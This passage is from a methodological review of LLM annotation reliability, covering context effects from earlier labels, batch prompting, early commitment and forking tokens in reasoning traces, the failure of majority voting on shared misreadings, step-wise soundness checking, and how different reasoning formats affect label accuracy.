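A single rationale has few steps in which new errors could build up. The running-sum results are more relevant when a project labels many texts in one conversation or lists them in one prompt. In both formats, the labels the model has already written become part of its context. (A provider's "batch" service is different, because it normally processes each request separately.)

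In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether earlier judgments change later ones. Twelve models judged, yes or no, whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 other judgments, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The model's usual verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because each usual verdict was the majority answer from at most ten randomly sampled runs. Earlier judgments had about twice as large an effect on the items that the model had judged least consistently in fresh conversations.

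Temkit concludes that models tend to follow their earlier answers, especially "no", but its scores for "no" indicate the opposite. After mostly "no" judgments, the average score was −0.113, which by the paper's definition means that "no" became *less* common. After mostly "yes" judgments, "yes" became about 5 percentage points more common. In a separate check of two models' token probabilities on the code questions, both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. The models therefore seem to have become more lenient after either history.

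This could partly be a contrast effect, in which an item looks better after a run of bad ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports something similar in a human annotator, who noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts. Temkit supplied the earlier judgments in the main experiment, and they were correct, so the results don't show whether one wrong label leads to another.

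Putting many texts in one prompt often has little effect on overall accuracy. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six models were within 2 percentage points as accurate with 100 tweets per prompt as with one tweet per prompt. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more and often returned output that the software couldn't read.

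The number of texts a model can label reliably in one prompt varies by model and task. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) reports that three Qwen3 models labelled news topics reliably only in batches of fewer than about 16. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 26B, given ten texts per prompt, produced unusable output for 72% of the texts in one task.

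*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that in over half of the prompt designs, labelling one text at a time was not the most accurate option. This is weak evidence for batching, because the researchers compared five batch sizes. If batch size made no difference, labelling one text at a time would still not be the most accurate option about 80% of the time.

Average accuracy can also hide errors that influence each other. A project could check for this by putting its texts in random order and comparing the error rate after a wrong label with the rate after a right one. Random order keeps hard texts from clustering, which removes the main objection to the ratio from Guo and colleagues. The comparison should cover texts at similar positions in the batch, in case accuracy changes through the batch. It should also exclude batches in which the model skipped a text, since every later label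 would then be matched to the wrong text. Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets and published the raw outputs, so researchers could run this check without labelling anything new.

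## Early commitment, and when repeated sampling misses it

A model can settle on a wrong answer early in its reasoning and show little doubt afterwards. Running the same text several times and comparing the answers exposes errors that vary from run to run, but not a misreading that most of the runs share. The model's token probabilities are another, weaker sign of error. Neither method shows whether the early reasoning caused the answer, so some researchers change single words or internal states and measure the effect.

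### Predicting failure from the opening tokens

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tested whether uncertainty near the start of a reasoning trace predicts a wrong answer. At each token they calculated five measures of uncertainty from the model's probabilities. One was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Another was the margin between the two most likely tokens,

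M = p₁ − p₂.

If a model gives "sister" a probability of 70% and "manager" 30%, the margin is 0.40. At 98% and 2%, it is 0.96.

The researchers took the average and the maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of a trace, and over the whole trace. For each length, they trained a simple classifier to predict from these ten numbers whether the final answer was wrong. They scored the classifier by PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the same as the share of wrong answers in the data.

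The commitment point is the length of opening text that best predicts failure, provided it does better than the whole trace. Thoria and colleagues interpret it as the point by which the model has locked onto a wrong path, so that later tokens only add noise. They call this committed failure, and they call it persistent uncertainty when the whole trace predicts failure best.

They found committed failure in 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. There were 20 combinations before they split one into four by difficulty. In one of the clearest cases, Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the first 256 tokens scored 0.43 and the whole trace 0.37. The pattern depended on the task as well as the model, since GPT-OSS-20B showed committed failure on two datasets and persistent uncertainty on two others.

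The advantage of the opening was usually small. Pooled over the 14 committed cases, it was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.020. Only three of the 14 cases had an interval that excluded zero. The researchers also report that the advantage was positive in all 14 cases, but their definition of committed failure required this, so it isn't evidence against chance. Choosing the best of up to six lengths also favours the opening, because the highest of several noisy scores will often beat the whole trace's score by luck.

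In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) found no such peak. They predicted errors by five small models using measures of how uncertainty changes over a trace, including its slope. On GSM8K, they could separate right from wrong answers using only the first 300 tokens, with a score of up to 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. But predictions for all five models improved steadily as they included more of the trace. The five included Llama 3.1 8B, which Thoria and colleagues classed as a committed failure on the same dataset. The choice of measures may explain the disagreement, since averaging over a long trace dilutes an early burst of uncertainty.

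A commitment point shows where a particular classifier works best, which may not be where the model settled on its answer. High uncertainty in the opening could simply mean the question is hard. The method also works better on long traces than on labelling rationales, many of which are shorter than its smallest window, 128 tokens (roughly 100 words).

### Voting on a shared misreading

The usual way to combine repeated runs is self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. The method samples several different step-by-step reasoning traces from a model and takes the most common final answer. It improved the accuracy of all four models in the original tests.

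Voting corrects errors that occur in a minority of runs. If a single run is right with probability p, and there are two possible labels, a majority of five independent runs is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

In the example of the suspended sister, the rationale opens with the right reading 70% of the time and a single run gives the right label 68% of the time. Suppose instead that the model opens with the wrong reading 70% of the time. A single run is then right only 32% of the time, and voting makes the result worse:

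| Likelier reading | One run right | Five votes right | Fifteen votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company suspended the sister | 68% | 81% | 93% |
| The company suspended the manager | 32% | 19% | 7% |

This effect would not show up in overall accuracy if a collection had equal numbers of posts that the model usually reads correctly and posts that it usually misreads. One run and a vote of five would each be right 50% of the time, because voting would correct errors on the first kind of post and add as many on the second.

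Agreement between runs can also make the wrong label look reliable. If every rationale opened by saying that the company suspended the manager, each run would reach the right label only 5% of the time. All five runs would then agree on the wrong label for 77% of such posts.

The same thing happens on real questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small models with a vote over 64 samples, and found that voting lowered expected accuracy on most of a set of hard science problems. The researchers also tried two ways of using a few samples to decide which problems to vote on, but neither prevented the losses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy didn't consistently rise with more votes because the tasks mixed easy and hard questions.

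With more than two labels, a vote can be right even when most runs are wrong. If 40% of runs choose the right label and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong ones, the right label should win, but it should lose if all the wrong runs choose the same label.

Reasoning seems to make that second outcome more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This remained true when Althoubi looked only at problems that each version got wrong.

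Giving more weight to confident runs didn't solve the problem. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In some cases, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on.

### Agreement is still the better warning

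Although voting can't correct a shared misreading, disagreement between runs is still a useful sign of error. Thoria and colleagues ran three models 15 times on each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement between runs predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the token uncertainty of a single run. Combining the two raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but none of the three gains was statistically clear on its own.

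These results don't fit the theory behind the study very well. Agreement should be least useful for committed failures, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Yet it was also far better than token uncertainty for Gemma 4 31B, the only one of the three models that showed committed failure on GPQA. Adding token uncertainty helped that model least, though the theory implies it should have helped most. With only three models and fewer than 200 questions, the mismatch could be chance.

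Token uncertainty was more useful for deciding which questions needed repeated runs. Gemma's majority vote was wrong on 20 of 196 questions, none of them among the 30% of questions on which a single run was most confident. Qwen3.5-9B's vote was wrong on 24 of 193 questions, none of them among the most confident 20%. This worked only after the researchers removed the tokens after the final answer, which distorted the confidence measure.

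A labelling project could try the same approach by accepting its most confident labels after one run and repeating the run for the others. It would need to test the confidence cut-off on texts with known labels and use a model whose provider supplies token probabilities. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Claude models supplied none at the time of the study.

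### Single words that change the answer

A forking token is a word or symbol that sends the rest of the text towards a different answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find these tokens and tested it on GPT-3.5:

1. The model writes one answer with step-by-step reasoning.
2. At every token, the researchers list the alternatives to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%.
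3. They put each alternative in place and have the model write 30 continuations from there.
4. They compare the final answers and look for tokens where the mix of answers changes abruptly.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on it nearly always answered Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. In the next step of its reasoning, it falsely placed Mia Sara in the film in the question. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the final answers were completely different. Because everything before that token was the same, this is good causal evidence that one early word can determine an answer.

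Many answers had no such turning point. The researchers found at least one abrupt change in 27% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MMLU questions and none of the coin-flip puzzles. In most of the other cases, the model favoured one answer throughout, so an early misreading in the text couldn't have changed which answer it favoured.

Forking tokens don't always come early or look important. On a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that gives 8.9, then stated the result as 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. It had given "9" a 54% probability and "8" a 29% probability. On a mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

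Finding these tokens takes a lot of compute. The method uses about a million tokens to analyse a single answer, and the researchers covered only about 30 questions per task. A labelling project could avoid most of that compute by testing only the words that matter to its codebook, such as the name of the suspended person in the sister's case.

### Steering before and after the deciding word

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether they could still redirect a model after a forking token. They told Llama 3.2 3B that selling a book for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and asked what the profit or loss would be at 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate the loss, and chose "3% loss".

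The mistake resembles a labelling error, because the number is right but the category is wrong. A 3% profit was still a likely answer before the word "loss", but a 3% loss was much more likely after it.

To steer the model towards the right answer, the researchers averaged its activations over 500 runs that ended in that answer and over 500 that didn't. They added the difference to the model's activations from a chosen token onwards and measured how much more often it reached the right answer. Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", then had almost no effect. Across the tokens in this example, steering success correlated with the right answer's original probability at 0.57.

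This suggests that a written category word can outweigh a change to the model's internal states. But the researchers steered only four examples in one small model, and a stronger or different intervention later in the text might have worked.

A separate test on ten questions used probes trained to predict the mix of answers Llama would give from each point in its reasoning. Probes on Llama's own activations had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes on the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the useful information was therefore available from the text, though Llama's activations contained some more.

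A written remark about confidence can also change an answer without adding any facts. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserted a tag rating the reasoning at 10% confidence and let four models continue. Phi-4 corrected its reasoning in 24.5% of cases, up from 3.0% without the tag. Mistral's rate rose only from 6.6% to 8.4%. A high-confidence tag in the same format led to fewer corrections in every model, so the stated level mattered and not just the interruption. These rates don't show how often a low rating would make a model abandon correct reasoning.

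### Answers that a probe can read in advance

Sometimes a model's activations reveal its answer long before the text does. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: training a probe on the model's activations, interrupting the model and making it answer, and asking another model to judge from the text so far whether the first model had reached an answer.

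On MMLU, the probe and the interrupted model gave the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before the reader of the text could. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had at least 90% confidence in one answer from start to finish. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed.

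On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the model worked out its answer as it wrote. The probe also found the answer later in the trace for smaller models. On MMLU, it started near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and improved sharply only in the second half.

If this pattern holds for labelling, a large model may settle on a label for an easy text before it writes a rationale, while the rationale may influence the label more when the model is small or the text is harder. Once the model has started writing, though, the probe's input also reflects the rationale so far, so the probe's success doesn't rule out an effect of those words.

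An answer that a probe finds early can still change. On a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the resulting answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model's reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. The model corrected its misreading because it returned to the Python version given in the question.

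Such reversals mostly occurred when the model was uncertain. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or suddenly realised something were about twice as common in traces where the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point. But these steps didn't consistently come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction, so a phrase such as "wait" doesn't reliably mark when an answer changes.

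### Checking each step without the earlier mistake

A reviewer can miss an early error because the later steps follow logically from it. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a method called ARES to avoid this. It checks each step using only the source material and earlier steps that have passed the same check:

1. ARES starts with the given facts as its premises.
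2. A language model estimates the probability that these premises support the first step of the reasoning.
3. ARES adds the step to the premises with that probability. A step that scores 20% therefore stays in about one run in five.
4. It checks the next step against the premises it now has, and continues to the end.
5. It repeats the process many times and averages each step's scores.

Suppose that a rationale for the sister's post reads, "The company suspended the manager. The employer therefore acted against the person she complained about." The checker sees that the sister is at home without pay and gives the first sentence 20%. The second sentence scores 95% if the first is among the premises and 5% if it isn't. Its average score is

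0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23.

An ordinary check that accepted the first sentence as a premise would give the second 95%.

You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains of rules, with some rules missing. In one chain, a step used a rule that didn't exist, and the next step applied a real rule to the result. A checker that used all the earlier steps as premises gave the later step a perfect score, while ARES gave it zero. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ARES had an average F1 of 0.90 across sound and unsound steps. The same model scored 0.63 when it judged the whole chain at once. ARES scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

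The advantage almost disappeared on more natural reasoning. On one benchmark, ARES scored 0.640 and judging the whole chain scored 0.643. On another, ARES scored 0.708 and checking each step against everything before it scored 0.699. The researchers explain that errors carried through less often in this material and that annotators didn't always mark the later steps as wrong.

ARES also needs many calls to the checker. The published formula requires 265 samples per step to estimate every score in a ten-step chain to within 0.1, although reusing the results of repeated checks reduces the number of calls. With 17 samples, performance was about the same on the artificial tasks but fell from 0.640 to 0.595 on one of the natural benchmarks. A labelling rationale has fewer steps, but a project would have to repeat the sampling for every text.

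The method also depends on the checker reading the source correctly. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the checker, ARES scored only 0.498 on one natural benchmark, partly because the model accepted steps as supported too readily. If a checker made the same mistake with the sister's post and gave the first sentence 90%, the second would score 0.86 and the misreading would pass.

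## Whether reasoning before labelling improves labels

Writing a rationale before labelling can help a model work out a difficult text, but it can also lead the model to build on a misreading. The best format depends on which effect is larger. In benchmark tests, written reasoning makes large models' labels slightly more accurate on average, mainly on irony and sarcasm. Some elaborate forms of reasoning make labels much worse.

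### Seven prompting strategies

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared seven prompting strategies on five sets of short English texts. The models sorted news items by topic, questions by the type of answer required, film-review sentences by sentiment, and two sets of tweets by whether they were ironic or sarcastic. The abstract mentions ten models, but the paper lists nine, four small and five large. The prompt gave the label names without definitions or examples. The researchers report running every combination five times.

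The strategies differ in what they could do to an early misreading, such as the claim that the company suspended the manager:

| Strategy | What the model writes | Possible effect on a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | Only the label | It never appears in writing, though the model can still misread the post internally |
| Chain of thought | One reasoning trace, then the label | The label depends on a single reading |
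| Long chain of thought | A much longer trace | The model has more room to return to the post and correct itself |
| Self-consistency | Several traces, with a vote on the label | It loses the vote if most traces avoid it |
| Tree of thoughts | Several candidate steps at each stage | The model can abandon the branch that contains it |
| Graph of thoughts | Steps that the model can merge and revisit | A later step can replace it or combine it with the right reading |
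| Bagging of cues | Separate fragments, each with a provisional label | It stays out of the other fragments |

Voting fails when most traces share the misreading, and tree search works only if each step can be scored reliably. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes a simple version in which a second request scores each step, and the model repeats any step that scores too low.

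### Results for large and small models

The table shows how much each strategy changed macro-F1 compared with direct labelling, averaged over the five large models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, here on a 100-point scale.

| Strategy | News topics and question types | Sentiment | Irony and sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Long chain of thought | +0.7 | +0.3 | +3.8 |
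| Self-consistency | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Tree of thoughts | −8.2 | −4.4 | +1.0 |
| Graph of thoughts | −1.2 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Bagging of cues | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Guo and colleagues describe the gains from a single trace and from voting as typically 1% to 3% on large models. Across all the large models and datasets, the average gains were smaller, at 0.5 points for a single trace and 1.0 for voting. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained much more from a single trace than the other models did, and without it the average change from a single trace was slightly negative.

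Gemini 2.5 Flash's baseline probably included hidden reasoning. The published efficiency scores imply that it used more than 500 tokens per tweet on the sarcasm task when asked only for a label, although the tweets averaged 16 words and a label takes only a few tokens. The hidden reasoning may be why the other strategies rarely helped Gemini. Without Gemini, the average gains are 1.0 points for a single trace and 1.5 for voting.

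The small models' results varied much more. A single trace lowered all four models' scores on question types, by an average of 6 points. Tree search lowered their scores by an average of 23 points on news topics and 27 on question types. On the sarcastic tweets, a single trace raised Qwen3-8B's score by 21 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 10.

The paper reports that many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct labelling. For GPT-5.2, a single trace used about twice as many, a long trace four times, voting 13 times and tree search 17 times. But the counts seem to exclude input tokens for at least one model, since Kimi K2's direct labels average about 13 tokens per tweet, fewer than the tweet itself would need. A project with a long codebook pays to process it on every call, so adding one short rationale may raise costs proportionally less than these figures suggest.

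The paper reports a run-to-run standard deviation of exactly zero for GPT-5.2's voting, tree search and graph search scores on every dataset, although the researchers used a high randomness setting. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to match that closely, so these scores may come from single runs.

### Factual and subjective tasks

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks than on factual ones. The results support this for irony and sarcasm but not for sentiment, which they also class as subjective. Large models already scored 94 to 95 on sentiment without reasoning, so there was little left to gain.

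Some of the largest gains may come from correcting a model's preference for one label. When Qwen3-8B labelled the sarcasm tweets directly, it was right only 32% of the time, while guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. The most likely explanation is that it gave most of the tweets the less common label. Tree search raised its accuracy to 80%, but this doesn't show that the model had misread all the tweets it mislabelled.

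The paper's examples show reasoning both correcting and causing errors. In one, a model labelled "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as not ironic, then corrected the label when it wrote a reasoning trace. In another, a model labelling directly correctly classified "What river in the US is known as the Big Muddy?" as a question about a location, but voting over several traces changed the label to "entity".

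Other errors may come from unclear labels. The dataset labels the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human", but a trace led one model to choose "description". That is a reasonable choice without the dataset's definitions, because the question asks for a description of a person.

The benchmark doesn't show whether early misreadings led to wrong labels. Guo and colleagues compared final labels and discussed selected examples, but they didn't change the opening of a trace to see whether the label changed too. The texts were also short and the prompts had no codebook, so the results provide little evidence about long posts with ambiguous pronouns or labels with detailed exclusions.

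### Emotion labels

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested reasoning on film reviews with two sentiment labels, product reviews with five, and online comments with 27 emotions. Seven of the models could run with their thinking mode on or off. Without examples in the prompt, thinking raised the average F1 score by 4.3 points on the 27 emotions but only about 0.5 points on each of the other two tasks. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, gained the most on emotions, 16 points, but took about 26 times as long per text.

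Huang and Wang emphasise that reasoning can harm simple labelling. On film reviews, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored up to 19.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, a different model. The gap disappeared when the prompt contained examples, so R1 was capable of the task. Comparing one model with its thinking mode on and off gives better evidence about reasoning, and shows little harm on film reviews.

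Huang and Wang found a plausible way for reasoning to cause errors. When a review was clearly positive, models often looked for minor faults, such as a weak subplot, and sometimes changed the label to negative. A model could describe every part of the review correctly and still give one part too much weight. They don't report how often this happened.

Henrichsen and Krebs (2025) report a clearer misreading in *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning*. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write a rationale before choosing one of six emotions. Given "i feel a little shaky and insecure", the model quoted only "a little shaky", interpreted it as possible excitement and chose "joy" instead of the correct label, "fear". The rationale left out "insecure", which would have made excitement unlikely.

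In another example, the model wrote that a text pointed towards joy but correctly labelled it "fear". So a label can contradict its rationale even when the model writes the rationale first.

Overall, the model trained to write rationales was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 49.7% for one trained to write only the label. But accuracy on "surprise", the rarest emotion, fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The result may not apply to large models that follow a prompt, because Henrichsen and Krebs trained a very small model on rationales written by another model that had been given the right label.

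### Reading several later positions

A model's label can also draw on later words without depending on a single rationale. In *Beyond the Next Token*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that the first word of an answer often doesn't indicate the label. After "My ACL paper is accepted. It is", Llama 2 13B continued with "a very good paper", where the useful word, "good", came third.

The probability of a label at a later position is a sum over everything the model might write before it, just as the probability of a label in reason-first output is a sum over possible rationales. Computing the whole sum is impractical, so the method approximates it by adding meaningless placeholder tokens after the text. The model makes a prediction after every token, including each placeholder, so a single pass gives label probabilities at several later positions. The method uses these probabilities without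 having the model write any of the text that would come before the label.

Like voting, even the exact sum would not correct a misreading that the model usually makes.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with more than 30 prompts for each. It raised Llama 2 13B's average accuracy from 56.5% to 68.7%, and Llama 2 70B's from 53.3% to 67.5%. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 10.2 percentage points to 0.9 in the smaller model, but only from 9.0 to 6.0 in the larger one. In the larger model, the standard deviation rose on two of the seven datasets.

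The researchers chose how far ahead to read separately for each dataset, which could make the results look better than they would on new data, but a single default setting also beat ordinary next-token prediction. The gains may be smaller with a current model, because a model that follows an instruction to write only the label doesn't begin with filler words. Gemma 3 4B labelled film-review sentences directly with 91% accuracy in the tests by Guo and colleagues, while Llama 2 13B reached 80% on a similar set with the placeholder method.

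A newer alternative is a decision model, which assigns a probability to every allowed label in one pass and writes no text. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with 19 language models. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points, at about one forty-fourth of the cost. The comparison somewhat favours the language models because the researchers picked the best of the 19 for each task after seeing the scores.

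Jev's confidence helps decide which texts need a second model. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's confident labels and sent the other texts to a language model, the combination did as well as or better than the language model alone, at a quarter to half the cost. But on a task about empathy in peer support, even Jev's confident labels were right only 38% of the time, roughly chance level. A model that writes no rationale can still be confidently wrong, and it leaves no written reasoning to check.

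### Asking a model to correct its labels

In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested whether models label better after seeing their earlier mistakes. Their sample prompt includes the remark "Oh, great, another Monday", followed by the wrong label, "positive", and the correct one, "negative". Someone who took "great" literally would make the same mistake.

The researchers tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 datasets. Each prompt contained eight examples with the model's original labels and the correct ones, followed by a new text and the model's first label for it. The model then wrote a final label.

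The method did no better than ordinary labelled examples when none of the original labels was wrong. Macro-F1 fell as the share of corrected mistakes rose, and the method did significantly worse than ordinary examples once a quarter of its examples were corrections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the corrections confused the models.

A more specific explanation is that the prompt made first labels seem wrong more often than they were. If all eight examples show a correction, the obvious pattern is to change the label every time, even though many of the first labels for new texts are right. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but its practical lesson is to label the sarcastic remark "negative" and leave out the earlier mistake.

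A simpler approach is to ask the model to reconsider its answer without giving it any new information. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this on 29 open models. The task closest to labelling was BoolQ, in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. A second attempt lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ. In a separate comparison of five prompt wordings on 11 models, all five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least.

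The overall change depends on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate,

where a is the accuracy of the first answers. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because it had many more right answers to spoil. If a model is right 90% of the time, reconsidering helps only if the recovery rate is more than nine times the harm rate.

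Reconsidering an answer works better when the model can check it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that reconsidering removed about two-thirds of the errors on logic formulas, where the model can test its answer against each condition. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, three of five models improved and two became slightly less accurate. Across types of reasoning task, the gains tended to be larger where AI judges had rated answers easier to verify.

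Labelling tasks vary in the same way. A model can check a label against a written exclusion, as the Apache critic did, but it is harder to check what a pronoun refers to.

### Choosing a format and testing it

Direct labelling with the full codebook definitions and a few labelled examples is a sensible first choice. Guo and colleagues found that four examples raised Qwen3-8B's direct score on news topics from 78 to 86, compared with 84 for a single reasoning trace without examples. On ironic tweets, direct labelling with examples scored 61, a trace without examples scored 66, and a trace with examples scored 78. But examples lowered Qwen3-8B's direct score on question types by 3.5 points.

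The main alternative to test is a short rationale before the label, especially if the label depends on tone, reference or exclusions. Fang and colleagues describe a structured format with an optional reasoning field, so a project that puts this field first can test labelling with and without a rationale using nearly the same code. It should turn off any hidden reasoning when testing direct labelling and check the output token count to confirm that it is off. Voting is worth adding only if the errors vary between runs, and these results give little reason to try tree search.

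The model should label the same set of hand-labelled texts in both formats, and the set should exclude any texts the project used to write its prompts. The most useful figures are how many labels change from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, when the model writes a rationale first. If 30 labels become right and 20 become wrong in a sample of 400 texts, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +6, so the sample is too small to show which format is better.

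F1 for each label would show losses on rare categories, such as "surprise" in the study by Henrichsen and Krebs. The project should also record the cost, the share of unreadable outputs and the variation across a few prompt wordings. If the labels will train another classifier, that classifier's accuracy matters too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), classifiers trained on about 26,000 hate-speech labels had macro-F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) within 0.008 of each other whether or not the labelling model had reasoned.

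To find out whether early misreadings matter, someone should read the rationales for the labels that changed from right to wrong and mark those that open with a misreading. The project can then resample those openings and compare the labels, as in the test for the sister's post. If correct openings make the right label much more common, the misreading was contributing to the error. The project could then have the model label similar texts without reasoning first, or check the opening before the model continues.
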